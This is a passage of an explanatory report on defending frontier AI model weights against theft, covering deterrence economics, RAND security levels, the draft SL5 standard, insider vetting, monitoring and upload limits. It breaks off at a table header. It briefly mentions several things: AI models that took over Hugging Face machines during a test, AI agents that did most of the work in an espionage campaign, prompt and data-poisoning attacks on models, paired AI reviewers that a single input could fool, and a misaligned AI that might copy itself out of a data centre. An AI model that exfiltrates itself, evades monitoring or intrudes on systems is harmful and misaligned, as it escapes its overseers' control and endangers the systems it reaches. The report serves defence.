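When the prize is much larger than the cost of an attempt, the right-hand side is very close to *c*/*G*, the break-even rule without a penalty. Ebel and Mitra use the term "Price of Deterrence" for the spending needed to get *s* that low.

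An illustrative example shows how an attacker responds as the defender spends more on security. A breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, an attempt costs the attacker 1, and each attempt initially has a 75 per cent chance of success. With no new defences, the attacker makes the equivalent of about 1.9 attempts. As the defender's spending rises to 2.2, the attacker increases its effort to about 3.7 attempts, but the chance of a breach still falls from 93 to 63 per cent. With further spending the attacker cuts back, and it stops altogether when the defender has spent 6.9. A company that sees more attacks after improving its security may therefore be making progress.

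Gordon and Loeb's approach ignores how the attacker reacts to the defender's spending. With the same numbers, a defender that assumes a single attempt however much it spends would do best to spend about 1.7. But an attacker who reacts would still get in about 69 per cent of the time, and the defender's spending and expected loss would total 8.6. The full Price of Deterrence is 6.9 and leaves no expected loss. Deterrence is therefore the cheapest choice in this example, although it costs about four times what Gordon and Loeb's model recommends spending.

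### A race to find the weakness

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, divide the defender's work into finding weaknesses before anyone exploits them and repairing the damage afterwards. They had in mind attacks such as prompts that trick an AI system into misbehaving. In their model, the attacker and defender race to find the same weakness. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker benefits until the defender makes a repair.

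| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | The rate at which the defender finds and closes a weakness before an attack |
| *μ* | The rate at which the defender repairs a successful attack, so that the average attack lasts 1/*μ* |
| *v* | The attacker's benefit for each unit of time that the exploit works |
| *r* | The rate at which one unit of the attacker's effort finds a usable weakness |
| *c*_A | The cost of one unit of effort, which the attacker pays in advance |

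An attacker who commits *a* units of effort finds weaknesses at the rate *ra*. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the combined rate, *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), and a win is worth *v*/*μ* on average. Its expected profit is therefore

(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c*_A*a*

For a very small effort, the chance of winning is close to *ra*/*m*, so each unit of effort brings in about *vr*/(*mμ*) and costs *c*_A. Later units bring in less, because the attacker is increasingly racing against itself. If the first unit does not pay, no amount of effort will. The attacker therefore stays away when

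*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*_A

This is the break-even rule applied to the first unit of effort, where the chance of success is *r*/*m*, the prize is *v*/*μ* and the cost is *c*_A. The defender can reach the threshold by finding weaknesses faster, repairing attacks faster, or both.

### Why a defender may stop short

Reaching the threshold is not always worth the money, because each equal increase in *mμ* reduces the attacker's chance of success by less than the one before. If *mμ* is a fraction *f* of what deterrence requires, the attacker's best effort has a 1 − √*f* chance of success. Going from nothing to a quarter of the threshold therefore cuts that chance from near certainty to a half. At 81 per cent of the threshold the chance is 10 per cent, and removing it takes the remaining 19 per cent of the protection.

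Majumdar and Chavan work out when the last ones are still worth buying. Let *L* be the defender's loss for each unit of time that a successful attack lasts, and *κ* the cost of raising *m* by one unit. If the speed of repair is fixed and existing defences do not already deter, full deterrence is the best choice only when

*κ* ≤ *Lc*_A/(2*vr*)

If *κ* is somewhat higher, the defender should buy more protection but let some attacks continue. If it is higher still, the defender should buy nothing and accept the risk.

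When the defender can also pay for faster repairs, deterrence becomes worthwhile if either better discovery or faster repairs are cheap enough. At intermediate costs, the best plan may be to buy some of both without deterring the attacker. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the defender improves both and still suffers a successful attack a third of the time, though the attack is much shorter than before. The paper's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data on real attacks.

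### Stolen weights cannot be repaired

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender can end a successful attack. A developer can block a malicious prompt or patch a server, but it cannot disable a thief's copy of the weights, a case their paper does not cover. The rough adaptation below keeps the formula but changes what *μ* measures.

Let *μ* be the rate at which the stolen model goes out of date. The average useful life of the copy is then 1/*μ*, and the theft is still worth *v*/*μ*. The rate *m* is now the rate at which the defender finds and shuts out an intruder before the copying is finished, which better monitoring would raise. The condition for deterrence is unchanged, but the developer now has little control over one side of it, because how quickly a model ages depends on the pace of the whole industry.

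For example, if a stolen model is worth $20 million a month to the thief, a unit of effort costs $1 million, and each unit gives the thief a way in at a rate of 0.02 a month, then the threshold *vr*/*c*_A is 0.4, with time measured in months.

| What ends the thief's benefit | *μ* per month | *m* needed | Average time to catch an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repair, after two months on average | 0.5 | 0.8 | About 38 days |
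| Obsolescence, at Ord's fourfold a year | 0.12 | 3.5 | About 9 days |
| Obsolescence, after a year on average | 1/12 | 4.8 | About 6 days |

A developer that plans its monitoring as if it could repair the damage from a theft within two months would choose *m* = 0.8. If the stolen model in fact stays useful for a year, the developer has only a sixth of the protection it needs. The thief would then do best to spend about $58 million for a 59 per cent chance at a prize worth $240 million.

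Rapid progress makes each stolen model less valuable, but developers still have to guard against theft because each new release gives thieves a target at the start of its useful life. A thief may also learn techniques from the weights that stay useful after the model is out of date, in which case *μ* is lower than the pace of new releases suggests.

The formula also assumes that the attacker knows *m*, which in practice it has to guess.

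### A company's loss and the public's

A developer deciding how much to spend on security will count its own losses, such as lower sales and a damaged reputation. Other people may lose far more if a thief uses the model to attack hospitals or gives it to a hostile army. Economists call such harms to outsiders externalities, a standard explanation for why private firms spend too little on security. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), from the University of Maryland, includes an article that modifies the Gordon–Loeb model to measure the shortfall.

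The adapted model shows how large the gap can be. This example keeps the illustrative numbers above, with a stolen model that stays useful for a year on average, and assumes that raising *m* by one unit costs $100 million. A theft costs the company $20 million a month and society, including the company, $200 million a month. The company starts with almost no monitoring.

| | The company's best choice | Full deterrence |
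|---|---|---|
| *m* | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Spending on monitoring | $30 million | $480 million |
| Chance of theft | 75% | 0 |
| Total expected cost to the company | $210 million | $480 million |
| Total expected cost to society | $1.83 billion | $480 million |

Full deterrence would save society more than a billion dollars, but the company would lose money by buying it, so the company is not being careless when it declines. A government could narrow this gap by paying for part of the security, requiring it by law or making developers liable for the harm that follows a theft. Appealing to the company's own interest would probably not be enough, because the company is already acting on it.

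### Cheaper attacks

AI is changing several of these quantities, mostly in the attacker's favour. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but considers it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. In the model, *c*_A falls and *r* rises. *V* may also rise, because better AI models are more worth stealing.

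The Hugging Face intrusion showed that a serious attack may now need little human work. OpenAI's models gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI chose the target or planned the operation. People account for a large part of an operation's expense on RAND's scale, and the only people on the intruding side were those running the test.

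Attackers are getting similar savings from AI agents, which work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Anthropic found that agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign by Chinese hackers, with humans stepping in fewer than seven times at critical points, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how the attackers combine tools built for legitimate security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

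The NCSC's report is less alarming about what these agents can do. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. They are also noisy, so a defender who is watching can spot them easily, at least until someone builds quieter ones. A frontier developer presumably has better security than the victims in the report, so those attacks are weak evidence of how it would fare.

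AISI's test is closer to the problem a developer faces, because Zero Energy had strong security and no planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in just over five hours. That was presumably one of the model's faster runs, since Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours. However, the test had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

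Even so, attacks this cheap change the break-even calculation. A thousand runs at $168 each cost $168,000. With a $2 billion prize and no penalty, they would break even at a one in 12,000 chance of success together. When *C* is close to zero, only the expected penalty and a very low *p* deter an attacker. With the penalty from the first example, the break-even chance would still be about 7.5 per cent, so nearly all the deterrence that cost used to help provide would come from the threat of punishment. That threat deters an attacker only if it expects to be identified.

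The effect on monitoring is just as large. If the cost of a unit of effort in the adapted model falls from $1 million to $100,000, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 4. For a model that stays useful for a year, the defender then has to catch intruders in about 15 hours on average instead of six days.

Defenders can use AI too. If it cuts the cost of monitoring by the same factor of ten, full deterrence still costs $480 million, because the defender needs ten times as much monitoring at a tenth of the price. Hugging Face's AI tools first flagged the July intrusion. But Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

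A defender can also make an agent's effort less productive. The NCSC recommends planting decoys, such as fake passwords that no legitimate user would touch. These give early warning and use up the agent's time and limited number of attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Decoys are a cheap way to raise an attacker's costs, but an attacker who pays $168 a run can afford to waste many runs.

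### Do states count dollars?

Critics can object that this analysis treats a government like a business. A state that fears falling behind its rival may care more about relative power than about profit, and may accept almost any loss to get a model that it thinks will decide the contest between them.

Relative power can be part of *V*. A state that wants to close a gap with a rival gains from a theft even if the model earns it no money, and it gains more if the theft hurts the rival. Copying weights hurts the rival less than destroying them would, because the rival can still use the original. The thief's improved position lasts only until the rival has a better model, so obsolescence matters to states that care about rank as well as those that care about money.

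For a state, an attack also uses up scarce resources other than money. Even a leading state can run few OC5 operations, and specialists who spend years on one developer's weights cannot spend those years on a rival's missile plans. Using a secret software flaw also risks exposing it. An intelligence agency would notice these losses even if the money were trivial to the state, though the people in charge may not weigh them carefully.

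Some evidence suggests that state hackers economise. The Russian actors who retrain open models avoid the expense of building their own. The FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups as well as criminals use Artex, the most prominent of the attack tools in the NCSC's report. This shows that states like to get the same result for less, but not that a high price would stop them from going after something they badly wanted.

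*Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) models two countries that invest in attack or defence across networked systems, and finds that they spend more when they value winning about equally. If two governments both believe that frontier AI will decide which of them leads, each may keep matching the other's spending. Treating the cost *C* as fixed would then understate what both spend.

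The objection is strongest when a government thinks the stakes are nearly unlimited. If it values a model at $200 billion instead of $2 billion, a $1 billion operation with the same expected penalty breaks even with about a 0.6 per cent chance of success. To keep the break-even chance at 10 per cent, the cost of the operation plus the expected penalty would have to be $20 billion. Defence also becomes more expensive. In Ebel and Mitra's example, a prize ten times larger raises the Price of Deterrence about elevenfold.

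Even a very determined state has reason to prefer a route that is likely to work. If an attack on a developer's weights has a one in a thousand chance of success, the specialists who would carry it out might achieve more by recruiting researchers, distilling the model or helping their own laboratories. A defender facing such a state can therefore gain more by making failure nearly certain than by making the attempt expensive.

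## Hardening data centres against covert theft

A covert thief has to reach the weights, copy them and get the copy out before anyone notices. Defenders can obstruct each step, and most obstacles make the theft slower, more expensive or easier to spot. RAND lists the protections a developer should have at each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5). The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers had just finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. That fits the assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3.

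### From SL3 to SL5

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows the main additions.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Setups physically separate from the outside world | A fully isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot output them |
| Interfaces | Software that makes copying hard | Simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Outside connections for critical production uses only |
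| Approval | Two people for changes to sensitive code | At least 24 hours for others to object | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Staff | Background checks; repeated screening for people with access | A reliability programme like the one for nuclear weapons staff | Physical protection and counterintelligence support |
| Suppliers | Security as good as the developer's own | Audits of all device hardware | Only in-house products or ones that a highly reliable source recommends |
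| Leaked signals | No specific measures | Protection against the simplest eavesdropping | Protection equal to that for Top Secret material |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | A further team that hunts for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A layer of defence is independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of beating each layer. The chance of beating them all is 25 per cent with two layers, about 6 per cent with four and about 0.4 per cent with eight. If the prize is worth $2 billion, a 0.4 per cent chance of winning it is worth about $8 million, so a $10 million operation would lose money on average. This calculation holds only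 if the layers are independent, and two layers that rely on the same chip or the same administrator can fail together.

RAND describes the staffing, delays and lost productivity its measures would entail but does not estimate their cost in dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closing the industry's security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, personnel and buildings. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

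RAND advises developers to get one security level working well before paying for the next, except where a measure takes years to prepare. The first attempt to turn SL5 into a standard focuses on those slow measures.

### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of detailed requirements for SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its technical track includes about 100 people from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Version 0.1 covers only requirements with long lead times, such as secure buildings, special chips and a staff vetting programme. It is an overlay on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. A company would still need most of the ordinary controls in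 existing high-security baselines.

NIST has started its own work on the subject. A July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), approaches it from the perspective of high-performance computing.

The SL5 standard is mainly meant for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut the model off from the internet, which a company that depends on serving its best model to millions of customers could not do. The standard protects research code and the model's inputs and outputs as well as the weights, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave to later versions the measures aimed specifically at a misaligned AI system, which might try to copy itself out of the data centre.

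### Fewer copies and fewer people

The easiest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights between servers but not onto laptops. At SL3, the weights exist in only a few places, such as one copy for training and one for the public service. Anyone who wants another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Researchers lose some time waiting for approval, but the developer needs no new technology.

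Deleting spare copies of the weights forces a thief to attack the best-protected systems. When this measure fails, it is usually because somebody forgot a copy. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the final weights. If one is on a badly protected server, an intruder can steal it without getting past the other defences.

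The next step is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a limit on what they take out, 50 work with them directly in an isolated room, and 20 copy them. It also suggests giving no outside company's service access and making employees renew their permissions regularly. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

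Programs need limits too, because a flaw in any program that can read the weights may give an attacker the same access. SL3 therefore calls for as little outside code as possible near the weights. This leaves an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw and may make one slower to find, though engineers lose some convenient tools.

### Interfaces that don't reveal the weights

Most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A customer sends and receives text. A researcher who fine-tunes the model (trains it further for some purpose) can often work through two functions. One runs the model on an input and returns the result from its last layer. The other takes an error signal at that layer and returns the matching signal at the input, which measures how a change in the input would affect the error. Neither function returns the weights, so a thief with the researcher's password would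 still have to find a way to extract them.

A function that looks harmless can leak all of a model's weights. If a program returns any single weight on request, an attacker can call it repeatedly until he has them all. Letting users choose the loss function, which measures the model's error, is also dangerous, because a skilled engineer can choose one whose results reveal the weights. Security staff therefore have to consider what both single and repeated uses of a function would disclose.

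Some research cannot be done through such narrow functions. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, need full access to the weights. Researchers who use these tools can run their own code under a limit on outgoing data, or work in an isolated room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. The room allows flexible work but is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

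At SL4, a simple device replaces software in enforcing the interface. Requests pass through the device, which can do only a few fixed things, so an attacker who takes over an ordinary server cannot reprogram the interface from there. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding wherever software can reach the most sensitive weights. Every program there must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. A researcher who normally changes a line of code and runs it again within seconds would have to wait for approval each time. To limit the damage to research, the standard allows faster experiments on the network outside the area that holds the weights.

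### Two-person approval

If two people must approve an action, a foreign intelligence service needs two helpers, who are harder to find when fewer people are eligible to approve. Suppose one employee in a hundred (again an illustrative figure) would help the service if asked, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the service could find one helper, or two, among the people with access.

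| People with access | At least one would help | At least two would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

Two-person approval barely helps when a thousand people can give it, because the service can almost certainly find a second helper. If only twenty people can, it cuts the chance that the service finds enough helpers from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. This calculation understates the danger if one helper can recruit a friend or the service places two agents itself.

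An attacker can get around a two-person rule by taking over two employees' devices and impersonating them. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must therefore wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder can't propose and approve it overnight. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting secret keys so that no one person can use them alone. These safeguards cause delays, especially in an emergency. The two-person rule also often fails because of a shortcut, such as a "force submit" button or a second way into the same files.

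AI agents weaken the rule. Gekker and colleagues warn that if one agent proposes an action and another reviews it, the two may share blind spots because they learned from similar data, so one malicious input could fool both. Human reviewers may get so many requests from agents that they approve them without reading them. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof over review by a second agent.

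### Vetting insiders

An ordinary commercial background check covers little more than criminal records and past jobs. A government security clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and lying on the form can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues cite two examples of why AI companies may need the more thorough check. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States, and a jury convicted an engineer who had copied thousands of pages of Google's confidential AI files while he worked there.

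Thiergart and colleagues try to approximate the clearance system without government powers. They sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and candidates for the top two levels are interviewed, as are their referees. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above must also report travel. The fifth level adds restrictions on what staff may do after leaving. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must always do so in groups of at least two.

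The standard calls for rescreening these people every 13 months, backed by continuous monitoring. At SL3, RAND calls for extensive screening of everyone with access to the weights every six months. The difference may reflect how much work a deep check takes, but it shows that experts have not agreed on how often to repeat one.

Vetting makes it slower and riskier to place an agent, because the agent needs a history that holds up when investigators question people who know them. It works less well against an honest employee who later falls into debt or is threatened. According to a US Defense Department study that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases that led to a conviction for taking information. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, though apparently nobody noticed any such behaviour in the other cases.

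A company can do only so much to vet its staff without the state's help. It has no counterintelligence service to tell it that an applicant's friend is a spy, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. Gekker and colleagues warn that strict vetting can also slow research, put off talented recruits and leave a company dependent on the few people it has cleared.

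### Monitoring

Good monitoring gives a thief less time. At SL3, staff inspect samples of the traffic to and from the weights, while software looks for warning signs such as unusually long connections or large outputs that are not text. The security team also compares the running version of important software with a protected reference copy, called a "gold image". A mismatch may mean an intruder has changed the software.

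RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server, though many experts doubt that they work.

At SL4, the security team lists the few kinds of communication that are normal and investigates everything else, rather than taking the usual approach of listing what looks suspicious. The logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder cannot edit them. The team also runs test software beside the weights. This software keeps trying to contact the internet, and if it succeeds, the team has found a gap before a thief does.

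These measures require specialist staff. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the SL4 team of 100 costs $50 million a year, which is modest beside the investment in a frontier model. Experienced people may be harder to find than the money to pay them. RAND wants at least ten people on that team to have dealt first-hand with the hacking groups of capable states, and few such people exist.

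Monitoring often fails because nobody responds to the alarm in time, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. Under RAND's SL4, the security team can therefore overrule product managers and even company leaders.

### Encryption in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit between machines. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls that computer may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an intruder has administrator access.

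The process starts with attestation, in which the chip proves its identity and shows what software it is running. If the proof is correct, the encrypted weights go into the trusted execution environment (TEE), which decrypts them, runs the model and sends out only the answer. RAND's conditions are that the TEE must resist physical attack, never release the key, and run only code that reviewers have audited and signed. An attacker who could once have stolen the weights with an administrator's password would then have to break the chip's protections or find a flaw in the approved code.

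RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on AI chips. By July 2026, according to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the systems that serve the two developers' models. Although security mostly benefits outsiders, developers have a commercial reason to adopt confidential computing, because banks and government agencies want proof that the AI company's own staff cannot read their data.

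It is less clear how much a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows computation, and Gekker and colleagues list proper measurements of the slowdown among the work still to be done. Engineers also can't see what is happening inside the TEE, which makes faults and break-ins harder to investigate. Most current projects cover only running finished models, which leaves training less protected.

Thiergart and colleagues found several gaps in the chips' security. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor can expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, which matters even more when an enemy holds the building. An attacker may also be able to combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data.

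The last problem has two possible solutions. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC uses the chip's built-in software to check that operations run in an approved order. Developers could also merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that the larger ones cannot leak data, alone or in combination. They could do this without waiting for chip makers, but it would make their own software harder to write.

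### A dedicated device for the weights

Gekker and colleagues want to go further and build a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing that involves them. It would resemble the hardware security modules that protect the internet's most important cryptographic keys, which use a key on request but never reveal it. In 2024, RAND proposed a version for AI that would also allow limited fine-tuning.

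Gekker and colleagues describe a design that stores the weights in a memory that can be written only once. Inputs, intermediate results and answers are kept in a separate memory. Fixed circuits connect the two and run the model, but they provide no path for the weights themselves to reach the second memory. An independent monitor raises a fault if it detects an invalid operation.

They expect this module to be easier to reason about than a TEE on a general-purpose chip. A TEE depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general instructions that an attacker could use to write a copying program. Because it could do so few things, engineers might also be able to verify it formally, by proving mathematically that the design never releases the weights. This is probably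 impractical for an ordinary processor, which is complex and has billions of transistors.

The comparison is sound, but the module would be far more complicated than the devices it is modelled on. Existing security modules contain fairly simple chips for cryptography, whereas this one would need the power of a full AI chip. A large model also runs across many chips, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without leaking it. Fixed circuits could become obsolete if developers changed the basic design of their models.

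Even a proof that the weights never leave the data centre would not prevent distillation, because an attacker could still train another model on the answers. Cryptographers have spent decades showing that a key can be used without being revealed, but no similar body of work exists for AI models.

Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 per cent. Leading firms estimate that adequate tamper resistance alone would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

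### Isolated networks

Cutting the weights off from the internet stops a foreign hacker from working entirely from another country. The attacker then needs an insider, a compromised supplier or a way into the building, all of which take longer and carry more risk of arrest or exposure.

The design by Thiergart and colleagues isolates the whole SL5 network, which can include offices and several data centres. Inside the network are "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the systems that use the weights directly. Each enclave stays within one facility, and a strict cap limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. Traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

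This could seriously disrupt training, because developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which exchange large amounts of data as they go. Under the standard, they might have to train each model at one site, or carry updates between sites on disks once a day, an idea that Thiergart and colleagues call speculative. They also doubt whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from the most capable states, and they ask other experts for evidence.

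Repairs also become slower, because at SL5 an engineer is not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a fault, even if an important service is down.

Isolation usually fails because people and equipment still cross the boundary. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reached isolated machines. RAND cites one news report that credits a Dutch mole with getting the worm in and another that traces its entry to hacked suppliers, and no firewall could have blocked either route.

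### Checking suppliers

A developer that has vetted its staff and isolated its network can still be exposed through the companies that supply its chips, software and air conditioning. At SL3, any supplier whose people or products could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer itself. At SL4, the developer also audits the code in all its hardware devices. RAND considers network cards and AI chips an especially large gap because outsiders can seldom inspect them fully.

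Popular machine-learning platforms depend on so many other software packages that they would probably fail an SL4 review. A developer would have to make a very large effort to secure them or write its own. Either step would stop attackers from relying on a single poisoned package, which can reach thousands of companies, and force them to prepare an attack on that particular developer.

Thiergart and colleagues add tests on a sample of AI chips before the buyer accepts a delivery. The tests check, for example, that the chip rejects unsigned code and that the host computer cannot read its protected memory. Inspectors may also X-ray important components. Testing a sample can reveal a batch of fakes but may miss one altered chip among thousands. An attacker who modifies a chip at the factory can bypass any safeguard that relies on it.

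Training data needs checks too, because an attacker can plant text or code in it that makes a model misbehave later. The standard holds all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's methods cannot reliably catch what a skilled attacker plants, so the rule will delay the use of outside data but may not stop such an attack.

### Shielding against leaked signals

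Computers give off radio waves and their power use varies as they work, and an eavesdropper with good equipment can sometimes recover secrets from these signals. TEMPEST is the American government's name for the problem and for the defences against it. SL4 deals with the easiest cases by keeping untrusted devices out of the room and sensitive machines away from windows and thin walls.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the rules for rooms in which American officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier against radio signals, and filters stop information from leaking through the power supply. The most sensitive machines also go in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold drop in power, across a wide range of frequencies. A spy would then have to get a receiver inside the shield, past guards and locked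 double doors.

Staff may not bring in phones or use wireless equipment, cameras or microphones, so they must leave the area even for a video call. The shield is weakest where pipes, cables and air ducts pass through it, and one careless repair can open a gap. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding when the room is already shielded.

A model's timing can leak information too. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires that random delays be added to outside connections and that the time a calculation takes not depend on the values of the weights.

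### Why the slow work comes first

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues deal with buildings and chips in the first version of the standard because developers can't change these in six months, whereas they can change passwords, permissions and many software settings.

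Features such as memory isolation take years to develop, and chip makers have to include them before they send a design to the factory. If a developer asks for them after the chips arrive, it can only work around the gap or wait for a later generation of chips. Vetting staff also requires investigators, legal advice and time to check people before they can do sensitive work.

Existing data centres are hard to convert because the shielding can't have gaps. Power lines, cooling pipes and network cables run through the walls, and builders would have to seal or reroute each one. They may need to move the machines to reach the floor and ceiling. Shielded racks take up space and have to let heat out, which the original cooling system may not allow for. If the owner designed a cluster to train models across several sites, putting the weights in one building may require more power there than the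 local grid can supply.

The lost computing may cost more than the construction. Suppose a $10 billion cluster is useful for five years. Each idle day would waste about $5.5 million, and a six-month closure about $1 billion. A developer could convert one section at a time, but builders and their equipment would then be working beside machines that still held the weights. A developer that installed the shielding when it first built the site could avoid the closure and run the building normally until it needed SL5.

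A developer that rents space has less control over these measures. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet even SL4's rules for storing weights, which require at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. The government could help by offering sites that are already secure. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, which guard nuclear material. They expect SL5 to take at least five years even with government help, so a programme that began in 2026 would miss the task force's dates. A state that expects security to improve has a reason to steal the weights before such sites open.

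## Limiting how fast weights can leave

Shielded buildings and redesigned chips take years, but a developer can start limiting its outgoing data much sooner. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists more than 100 new security measures, including "preliminary" limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It describes these limits as more experimental than the other measures. To set them up, Anthropic had to trace how data flows out of its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intruders.

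Capping the rate of outbound data helps protect model weights because they are so large. Stolen passwords may take up only a few megabytes, which can leave unnoticed in a second, whereas weights take far longer to send under a cap, even if the thief controls every server behind it. Part of a model is worth much less than the whole, so the thief also has to stay hidden until the transfer finishes.

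### How long a theft takes

For illustration, a thief sending out a 2-terabyte model at 1 megabyte per second would move about 86 gigabytes a day, which the operator of a large service might not notice. The table shows this case and what happens if the thief compresses the file first. It assumes that monitoring takes a week on average to detect the transfer, with the same chance of detection each day.

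| Size of the stolen file | Time to leave at 1 MB per second | Chance of finishing undetected | Flow that would make the theft last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes, uncompressed | 23 days | 4% | 63 KB per second |
| 125 gigabytes, 16 times smaller | About a day and a half | 81% | 4 KB per second |
| 20 gigabytes, 100 times smaller | Under six hours | 97% | 0.6 KB per second |

The last column shows the limit on unexplained flow, which is outgoing data that the developer cannot account for. A year's delay would also make the stolen weights less valuable, because training costs fall quickly.

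In the draft SL5 standard, hardware enforces the cap. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit that holds even if nobody notices the theft and every other control has failed. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cables and feeding it to several independent counters. Some counters could be made using unusual manufacturing processes, to reduce the risk that one hidden backdoor disables them all.

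Devices that limit how fast data leaves can be simple because they only need to count it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* distinguishes limits that measure only the amount and rate of communication from network taps, which typically read its content. A device that only counts data does not need to read customers' conversations, but it also cannot distinguish a model's answers from part of its weights.

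### How far a thief can shrink the file

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately and run quickly. A thief can accept a file that needs expensive repair before it works. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the file could be if it didn't have to work without repair. They compressed two small open-weight models from Alibaba, restored them with further training and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

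| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
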